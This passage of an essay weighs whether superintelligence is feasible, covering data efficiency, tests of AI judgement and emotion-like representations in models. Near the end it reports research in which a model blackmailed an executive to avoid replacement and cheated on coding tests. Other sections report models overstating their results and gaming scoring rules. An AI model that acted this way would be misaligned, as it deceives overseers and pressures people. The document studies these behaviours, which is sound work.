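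- Lee and colleagues first trained a model on patterns that simple random rules generate on a grid. These contain no facts about the world, yet 160 million tokens of them prepared the model for language better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. The model seems to have learned how to work out a hidden rule from examples.

Neither synthetic text nor reinforcement learning adds an observation of the world. In the weather example, averaging a hundred copies of one thermometer reading would not make the estimate more accurate. Synthetic text helps a model get more out of what people have already recorded. Reinforcement learning can go further when the checker is reliable, because running a program or verifying a proof reveals something that nobody had written down. But we can't check a peace treaty or a treatment for depression this way until we see the outcome.

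### How much less data people need

If machines learned as efficiently as people, the remaining text would be more than enough. They appear to be very far from that.

| Skill | Person | Machine | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language by age 13 | 100 million words | 15 trillion tokens (Meta's Llama 3) | about 120,000 times |
| Language by adulthood | 200 million tokens | tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | 50,000 to about a million times |
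| Driving | 20 hours' practice | training data for Waymo's and Tesla's cars | 1,000 to 10,000 times, even counting the driver's first 16 years |
| The video game StarCraft II | under a year to become competitive | 13,300 years of play to reach the top league | over 13,000 times |

The figures in the first row come from *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), though that paper puts the gap at only a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The figures in the next two rows are Patel's, and the StarCraft figures are from the LessWrong essay. According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

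The essay argues that most of this gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager learning to drive already knows about objects, roads and other people's intentions, while an untrained network starts with no knowledge. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could not recognise ladders, keys or enemies. The time people took to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Once trained, a language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example.

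Patel answers that evolution can't have supplied much of that knowledge directly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, less than a gigabyte of information, while leading models take up terabytes. People born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others, even though they miss the large amount of data that sight or hearing supplies. Models that have finished pretraining still need enormous numbers of examples for each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

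A more direct test is to train a model on what a child hears. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports on models trained on transcripts of recordings from children aged 6 to 36 months. With more of this data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less at meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. That fits the view that children learn what words mean largely by seeing and doing things, which a transcript leaves out. It doesn't settle whether a model that could also see and handle things would learn as well as a child.

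Size alone probably won't let models learn from as little data as people do, even though larger models learn more from each example and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a leading model has adjustable numbers. In the usual formula for predicting loss, one term shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the data grows. Patel calculates from this formula that even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed for a given loss only about tenfold. Xu and colleagues found that the formula fits badly when data is scarce, but this strengthens Patel's case, because in their experiments limited data hurt the performance of larger models more than the formula predicts.

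Better methods might let machines learn more from the same data. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, beat the human benchmark on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, although it still did badly at some games with rare rewards. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recordings, by practising inside its own simulation. It did much better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. According to the essay, similar methods should help language models but would require much more computing for each real example.

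In a reply to the essay, the neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes said that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he says, developers would have used it, because it would be far easier than Waymo's approach. The essay's author still gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could drive as well as a person.

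Byrnes seems right that something is missing, but whether it matters depends on the work. Patel points out that developers can afford very inefficient training for common tasks, because the cost is spread over billions of later sessions. That reasoning applies to bookkeeping and routine programming, but not to a new disease with forty known patients, where a superintelligence also has to be much better than the best specialists. The data premise therefore looks much safer as a claim about well-documented fields than about "practically every field".

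### Learning after release

A person in a new job improves for years. A released model can use the information available during a session, such as a company's documents and the record of its current task, but its parameters normally don't change after training. When the session ends, it keeps only what someone has saved as notes, and what it learned in training becomes more out of date each day.

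Developers can train a model further on new material, but teaching it the contents of a small, specialised collection usually takes a lot of text. When Kim and colleagues gave an already trained model extra mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion, using about 17 times less data. Even so, 4 billion tokens is 20 times what Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood.

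The LessWrong essay suggests that continual learning in fields without easy checks would need a simulation of the world in which the model can practise and a way to compress recent experience into its weights. Researchers have built versions of both for narrow uses. One reply to the essay warns that without a breakthrough here, human-level AI might still be slow to learn deep skills, so superintelligence would not quickly follow. Ten or twenty years is a long time to work on a problem that every large developer wants to solve, and some of them hope that automated AI researchers will solve it. But no known method yet works and only needs to be scaled up.

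### Limits of prediction

Some sceptics think the world itself limits what any machine can learn to predict. According to Lawrence, perfect prediction would require a complete model of how the world works, complete data about its present state and enough computing power to work out the consequences. Nobody ever has all three. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors in the data grow until, as he wrote in 2016, "things become too misty to compute any more".

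The estimate of 22.4 degrees has a typical error of about 0.9. If errors in the forecast double every two days and the forecast is useless once they exceed 7 degrees, it stays useful for about six days. Starting with an error a thousand times smaller would add about ten doublings, or twenty days. But averaging independent readings reduces the error only with the square root of their number, so those twenty days would require a million times as many thermometers, and another twenty would require a million times as many again.

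Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are near them. His paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run. The best forecasters predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did 100 days ahead. They also beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. At least some of these top forecasters spent only a few hours a day on the tournament, so Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the other participants did.

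People can hold only about three causes and six steps in mind when they imagine how events will unfold, and Sotala thinks a machine could go further for that reason. It would not need a plan that covered every possibility. Expert chess players can't work out a whole game from the first move, but they respond better than novices to whatever happens.

This reply is strong, but it shows only that it's possible to forecast better than the average forecaster. It doesn't show how much better than the best forecasters it's possible to do. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of people who read newspapers, so there may be almost nothing to learn in such fields.

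That matters less to the claim about superintelligence than it seems to, because the definition compares machines with people, not with perfect foresight. In the AI Futures Project's test, the required lead depends on the gap between the best human and the median professional, so where that gap is very small, a machine needs only a very small lead.

### How a shortage of data would show

People and machines need feedback as well as data to become skilled. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Those in the first group face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but those in the second often never find out.

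If useful data is running short, AI should improve quickly where answers can be checked and slowly elsewhere. Some evidence shows a pattern like this, but progress may depend instead on whether developers have trained models for the task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on its other measures but not on an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A computer can easily check their answers, but recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on work under such restrictions.

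Uneven progress could also mean that developers have chosen to work on mathematics and code first. Suppose a company's model improves from 60% to 90% on new mathematics problems in a year, but only from 40% to 43% at settling commercial disputes, as judged by experienced mediators. The company then buys ten times as many expert examples of disputes over building contracts. If the model gets better at settling disputes of every kind, the company had been giving the subject too little attention. If it gets better only at disputes over building contracts, the model needs new examples for each narrow topic in every field, and data is a serious constraint.

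Developers can buy examples of building disputes, but spending more won't show any sooner whether a research programme was worth starting or whether a drug is safe over ten years of use. A machine that has to learn from such outcomes must either wait for them or find earlier signs that predict them.

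## Testing machines for judgement

People often have to act long before the outcome is clear, so they rely on judgement. The third premise of the argument is that machines will have judgement too.

A machine could be good at some kinds of judgement and bad at others, so each needs its own test. Suppose asthma admissions rise in one city. An epidemiologist has to decide whether the rise deserves a study, and then whether to compare districts or follow individual patients. When the results arrive, she has to weigh a striking pattern among 40 children against a less striking one among 4,000. She also has to decide whether her report is ready to send, and to estimate for the health department how likely admissions are to rise again next winter.

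| Part of judgement | What a fair test needs | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Experts compare questions from people and models without knowing the source, and later work shows which were fruitful | People choose the question and the model gets the credit |
| Choosing a method | A problem with an unpublished solution and a known human result for comparison | The model has already read the solution |
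| Weighing evidence | Messy data, and graders who know the subject well | Tidy data with one right answer |
| Assessing one's own work | Good and bad work mixed together, with expert verdicts on both | All the work is bad, so a model that rejects everything looks discerning |
| Forecasting | Questions that nobody can answer yet | The answers are already online |

### How tests go wrong

The best-known problem with testing models is that the answers may be in their training data. Signal65's *Pinnacle Measuring Correct Work* (2026) cites a Microsoft Research team, Zhao and colleagues, who rebuilt a widely used academic test to exclude questions that models might have been trained on. A leading model that scored 88.0% on the original scored 73.4% on the new version. Signal65 attributes the whole gap to memorisation, but harder questions in the new version could explain some of it.

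Expert graders are slow and expensive, so testers often use another model instead. RAND, a research organisation, warns that such graders can be biased and inconsistent and can disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields. This is a serious flaw in a test of judgement, because the grader may itself lack the judgement being tested.

Testers also like tasks that a program can score, but whoever sets such a task has usually made the difficult choices already. Even tests based on paid work have this weakness. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three such tests for Epoch AI and found the tasks so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not mean a model could do a whole job.

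Some developers have instead submitted papers written by AI to academic conferences. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why an acceptance proves little. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat review would have rejected about half the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only those that are accepted.

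### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence that they could have invented it.

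A similar test by the AI company Prime Intellect helps show how small those percentages are. In it, AI agents try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. They start from a version that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record in the public contest is 2,600. An agent that achieved 15% of that reduction would need about 3,187 steps, and one that achieved 2% would need about 3,276.

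Models have done better in other tests of this kind. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turned models' ideas into code, ran the experiments on many chips at once and used the results to guide the next round of ideas. It found a method for the later stage of training that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for a standard one. The model didn't have to pick out the good ideas in advance, because the system could test a great many. Where experiments take few resources and a program can score them, searching can replace a good deal of judgement.

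Newer models also seem to have better ideas to search through. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Fable introduced new ideas, while two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mostly adjusted existing settings, for instance by cutting the number of passes through the data from 10.5 to between 9 and 9.75. The "specification gaming" in the title means satisfying the letter of a scoring rule while defeating its purpose, which is a risk whenever a program does the scoring.

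### Weighing evidence in research

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test, which they call a shadow evaluation, that avoids most of these problems. An agent works on the central question of a finished paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the question.

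The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running models and a separate budget for chips. It searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical faults it encountered. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

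The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, but the agents had dropped the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

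A rough calculation shows how far the agent overreached. Suppose there is a 50% chance that useful signals exist and that, if they do, each signal the agent tries has a 5% chance of being useful. Even if useful signals exist, six attempts would all fail about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Six failures should therefore lower the probability that useful signals exist only from 50% to about 42%.

In interviews for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, AI researchers predicted that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Their prediction about engineering has held up well. But these agents had reasonable ideas and failed to test them properly, a different weakness from the one the researchers expected.

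Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have favoured their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and found nearly all the same failures. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research like this, rather than improving a score that a program can measure.

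### Knowing when work is good enough

The agents in those projects had plenty of warning that their papers were weak. Each could send drafts to a separate reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts did later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

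Kirgis and colleagues do not conclude that models can already recognise bad research and only need to act on what they find. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The reviewer also buried the most serious faults among minor ones. Someone could check fairly easily whether it can tell good research from bad by giving it a mixture of papers that experts had accepted and rejected. If it can, developers could train models on its verdicts, much as they train value functions to estimate how well a course of action will turn out, and progress could then be quick.

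Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff set the standard they would expect of an employee, so a score of 100% would mean they could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

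In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would first have suspected the experiment's setup.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which staff graded by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to be wary of using models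 as graders.

A score of 82% doesn't mean that the model is 82% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be passing the easier items on the list, and that a report with one badly misread result can be worse than no report.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, was more impressed. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes asking the model for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. It made a video with a twist ending on the first attempt, and he thought the video showed creativity and judgement at about the level of a human expert. He also thinks AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Both accounts can be right, because Mollick's open-ended request was easier to satisfy than a fixed standard. Epoch AI's designers wanted a clean chart in the house style, and Fable 5.1 gave them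 a cluttered one.

### The dispute over mathematics

AI's record in mathematics is much stronger. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, so they can't have come from teams of thousands of agents like the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes equations.

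The results are good evidence that models can choose methods well. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer calls two of OpenAI's solutions deeply creative. Both use a favourite technique of his, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics, on problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Aaronson also credits the papers with "clever new ideas" in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). However, OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much direction the model had on the others.

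People chose all 4,000 problems, which Toby Ord thinks matters a great deal. In an essay on his website, he accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees hardly any sign that it can pose deep questions or open up important new areas of mathematics, as Patel reports. A good question or a new concept can lead to decades of work, so mathematicians value it at least as much as a proof.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, so the ability may matter less than people assumed. He argues that it matters even less in AI research. AI companies want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why, whereas mathematicians want understanding and often care about a conjecture mainly for the theory it might inspire. Working through thousands of well-defined ideas and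 combining findings from neighbouring fields would therefore be far more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians.

His main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a way to carry information across long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner.

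Patel concedes that AI has tended to make progress in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples. A counterexample disproves a general claim with a single case, so a machine might find one by searching, without much insight. Newer evidence suggests that he conceded too much. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also made up about a fifth of OpenAI's October release (78 of 372).

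The count includes the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end, so human judgement about methods still contributed to at least one of the greatest results.

None of this answers Ord's main point. People have already posed the famous open problems, so a machine could solve every one of them without ever posing a good question of its own. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier is often just asking the right question and letting the model work. Two models that were already public could prove one of the ten results once people knew to ask.

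Patel is probably right that companies can make a lot of progress in AI without machines that ask profound questions. But Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method should have suited his argument, because the goal was clear and the models could measure their progress. They still achieved only 15% and 2% of the human gain. Persistence alone was not enough for those models, although newer ones may do better. His reply is also weaker for superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, because a machine that surpasses the best scientists in practically every field must be better than them at choosing what to study.

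Researchers have hardly tested that ability directly. For a fair test, they could mix questions from models with questions from leading specialists, hide who wrote each one, and ask other specialists which they would spend a year on. It might still take a decade to find out which questions were fruitful. A quicker test would be to train a model only on documents written before, say, 2010 and compare its proposals with what turned out to matter, provided the developer could keep out every later document.

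### Forecasting

Forecasting is easier to test fairly because the answers don't exist yet and so can't leak. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares models' forecasts of future events with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments like the one Philip Tetlock helped run.

The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gives and the outcomes, which count as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

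In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 28 and 32 percentage points (their square roots). The best models were already more accurate than the public. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

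Developers have released several generations of models since GPT-4.5, so the best may well now match superforecasters on questions like these. But people write the questions, and many come from prediction markets, where a model can do well by staying close to the current price. No such price exists when a government wants to know how a new pension system will affect birth rates in fifteen years.

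### How fast the weak parts are improving

The clearest trend comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work. Human judges compare an agent's work on real projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the test's release in late 2025 matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Since then, Opus 4.8 has reached 8.3% and Fable 5 has reached 15.8%.

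The odds of success have therefore risen about sevenfold, from 1:39 to roughly 1:5. Another rise of the same size would take the best agent to 58%, and one more would take it to 91%. If each took a year, agents would pass 90% in 2028. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the newer agents had better supporting software. The index also doesn't test how well agents choose what to do, because the client decides what the project is for.

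Epoch AI's results are more uneven. The best average score on its staff's work rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, if the two rounds are comparable, but OpenAI's model stayed at 65%. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so staff dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in their daily work. Earlier, in February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his own job, and the models failed every task. *How close is AI to taking my job* gives his forecasts, including a 50% chance that by mid-2028 an AI could take an article from a draft to publication on the organisation's websites without help.

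Models already choose methods extremely well in mathematics, where a computer can check each step, and they forecast short-term events about as well as very good human forecasters. They are much weaker at weighing messy evidence and at recognising when to start again. Those weaknesses look likely to shrink a great deal within ten years, because employers notice them, experts can grade them and developers can train against them. Forecasts of how well models will choose important questions deserve much less confidence, because nobody has a score for that skill that could show a trend. Such a score would be hard to make. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR could count AI's solutions to problems on existing lists (three by August), but found it difficult to put a value on AI's other contributions.

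## Asking whether superintelligence needs something like emotion

The third premise requires machines to have both judgement and something that works as emotion does in people. The reasons for the second requirement come from early work on computer models of thinking and from studies of people with brain damage. The requirement may seem odd, since strong emotion often makes people think badly.

### Emotion as an interrupt

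Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave the classic account in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967). He was responding to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had pointed out that human thinking is closely tied to emotion and serves many motives at once, while programs of the time had no emotions and mostly pursued one goal.

Simon assumed that a mind can attend to only a few things at a time. It can still serve many goals by queuing them, as long as it has rules for when to leave one and start the next. It might move on from a goal when it has reached it, when the result is good enough, when it has spent too long, or when several methods have failed. Simon called the last two rules impatience and discouragement, but he didn't think any of this required emotion.

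A queue fails when something can't wait, as when a person thinking about what to buy for dinner has to jump out of the way of a car. So the mind also needs a process that watches for urgent needs while the main work continues, and that can interrupt the work and set new goals. Simon identified this interruption with much of what people call emotion. He treated the racing heart and the feeling of fear as results of the interruption, and largely left them out of his theory.

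Simon's account also explains why emotion fades with practice. Someone learning to ride a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, but a skilled cyclist balances automatically and rarely needs to.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, went further in his 2006 book *The Emotion Machine*. In his view, each emotional state changes how someone thinks, as well as what they think about, by switching some of the mind's resources on and others off. An angry person, for example, may act faster and more forcefully but plan less carefully.

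Computers have had simple interrupts for decades. Pressing a key, for example, makes a processor briefly set aside its current task. The hard part is recognising what deserves an interruption. Suppose an AI agent is writing up a laboratory's results when a freezer full of samples starts to warm. A temperature alarm can interrupt the agent. But if a technician mentions in passing that someone mislabelled last month's samples, the agent should also stop writing, and no simple alarm would catch the remark, because seeing why it matters takes judgement.

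### The Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. These patients have average intelligence and memory but make poor decisions in daily life, according to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*. They don't seem to weigh long-term consequences against short-term ones.

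Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Experience links options with bodily reactions, such as a tightening stomach, and these help to steer people away from bad options. His colleague Antoine Bechara led the design of a card game, the Iowa gambling task, that tests the idea:

1. The player starts with $2,000 and makes 100 choices from four decks of cards, trying to win as much as possible.
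2. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from decks C and D pays $50.
3. Some cards also carry a loss. After the losses, ten cards from A or B cost the player $250 overall, while ten from C or D earn $250.
4. Sensors measure how much the player's skin sweats, which is a sign of emotional arousal.

Deck B is especially tempting, because nine of its first ten cards carry no loss and the other costs $1,250. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* reports that healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients preferred the bad ones throughout. The patients' skin reacted to wins and losses, but *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* notes that it never came to react differently before a choice from a bad deck than before a choice from a good one.

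In 2004 the psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland argued that healthy players don't need a hunch, because they can learn early in the game which decks are good. They thought Bechara's team had missed this knowledge by asking vague, open-ended questions. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes Maia and McClelland's more sensitive questionnaire, which asked players to rate each deck, explain the rating and give the deck's average result. If players already know that deck B loses money, that knowledge could explain both why they avoid it and why they sweat before choosing it.

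Later evidence for the bodily signal is modest. In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and success in the game, so differences in sweating would account for only about 5% (0.22²) of the variation in players' results. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* goes further, citing "rather overwhelming evidence" against an important role for the body's responses in producing emotions. Damasio's defenders reply that brain imaging and drug studies also support him. They add that his critics wrongly assume that the markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning, according to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*.

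The disagreement about why the patients make bad decisions matters less for machines than for psychology. If Maia and McClelland are right, knowing the average result of each deck is enough to choose well, and a computer can easily work that out. If Damasio is right, a good decision-maker also needs an early signal that an option is bad, but engineers already know how to build such a signal.

### Value functions

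That signal is a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward is likely to follow from a given situation. In simple reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function lets it learn along the way, much as a chess player who carelessly loses a queen can tell the move was a mistake before the game ends.

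Many programs learn a value function by comparing successive estimates. After each step, they calculate an error:

error = reward + (discount × next value) − current value

The discount is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Suppose an agent repairing some software values its current situation at 6. It then reproduces the fault and values its new situation at 10. It has earned no reward yet, and the discount is 0.9, so the error is 0 + (0.9 × 10) − 6 = 3. The step went better than expected, so training raises the estimate for the earlier situation and makes the agent more likely to take that step again. If the new situation had been worth only 5, the error would have been −1.5, and the agent would have learned that the step was a mistake long before anyone graded the repair.

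The same arithmetic can handle the gambling task. Each card is a separate event, so the program can ignore the next value and move its estimate for a deck a tenth of the way towards each result. In the original game, the first eight cards of deck B pay $100 each, which raises the estimate from 0 to about 57. The ninth pays $100 and costs $1,250, a net loss of $1,150. The error is about −1,207, and adding a tenth of it lowers the estimate to about −64. No card in deck C loses more than it pays, so that deck's estimate stays above zero and the program switches to it. A few lines of code can avoid the patients' mistake without a body or feelings.

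Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, compared emotions with value functions in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought the case might mean that emotions adjust people's value function in some important way that evolution has built in. He said that teenagers learning to drive can correct themselves without a teacher's score because they already sense how well they are doing.

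He also thought that emotions work in so many situations because they are simple. But they can mislead us when the world changes, as hunger does where food is plentiful.

Sutskever expected a value function to make training more efficient, but said that anything a developer can do with one is also possible without it, "just more slowly". His comparison therefore supports a claim about the speed of progress more than a claim that machines lack something they need. He was more worried that models apply what they have learned to new situations much less well than people do.

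Learning a good value function is also harder for research than for chess. A chess program can play millions of games to learn which positions tend to win. Research projects that take years provide far fewer finished examples to learn from. Patel pointed out to Sutskever that DeepSeek's researchers had suggested a half-finished attempt may be hard to judge even in programming, because a model can start with a wrong idea and then correct it. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

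### Emotion concepts inside language models

Engineers have to decide to build a value function, but language models learn representations of emotion from human text without anyone planning it. Representing a customer's anger, for example, helps a model predict what the customer will write next.

Researchers look for these representations in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They average the activations for text about one emotion and subtract the average across many emotions, which leaves a list of numbers, or vector, for that emotion. They can then add the vector to the activations, or subtract it, while the model runs and see what changes. This technique is called steering.

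*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to control which of six emotions a small Llama model expressed. Steering produced the intended emotion in 91.22% of responses, and directly altering the individual components that contributed most to each emotion did so in 99.65%. But simply asking the model to express the emotion worked 98.96% of the time, and the experiment tested only the tone of the model's writing, not its decisions.

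In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested the decisions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and extracted a vector for each emotion from its stories. The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For instance, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to a dangerous level.

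The team then steered the model in three kinds of test. In the first, it chose between pairs of activities, and the team turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. In the second, it played an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In the third, it had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass.

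| What the researchers altered | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added "blissful" to some activities | Preference for those activities | Up 212 Elo points on average |
| Added "hostile" to some activities | Preference for those activities | Down 303 points on average |
| Added "desperate" | Blackmail of the executive | 72% of trials |
| Subtracted "calm" | Blackmail of the executive | 66% |
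| Added "calm" or subtracted "desperate" | Blackmail of the executive | 0% |
| Went from subtracting "desperate" to adding it | Cheating on the coding tests | From about 5% to about 70% |
| Went from subtracting "calm" to adding it | Cheating on the coding tests | From about 65% to about 10% |

On the usual Elo scale, a rise of 212 points means the model would choose an activity about 77% of the time over one that had been equally attractive, and a fall of 303 points means it would do so about 15% of the time. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a blackmail rate of 22% without steering across a set of similar scenarios. That figure is for an early version of the model, and the released version rarely blackmails. The steering changes in the blackmail test were small, at 5% of the typical size of the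 model's activations.

The "desperate" vector also rose without steering when the model's code kept failing, and fell once the model had passed the tests by cheating. This looks a little like Simon's interrupt, because repeated failure preceded a switch from solving the problem to getting past the tests. The result also shows that an emotion-like structure can make work worse. At high levels of the "angry" vector, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its means of blackmail.

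Other researchers have found that steering can improve performance. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered three dimensions of emotion in the small model Qwen3-8B: positivity, intensity and sense of control. Moderate levels usually worked best. Compared with a neutral setting, an agent's success rate rose by 28.0% with a greater sense of control, 16.7% with more intensity and 16.0% with a slightly more negative emotion. These figures are the best of several settings, selected after the results were known, so they probably overstate what a user would gain.

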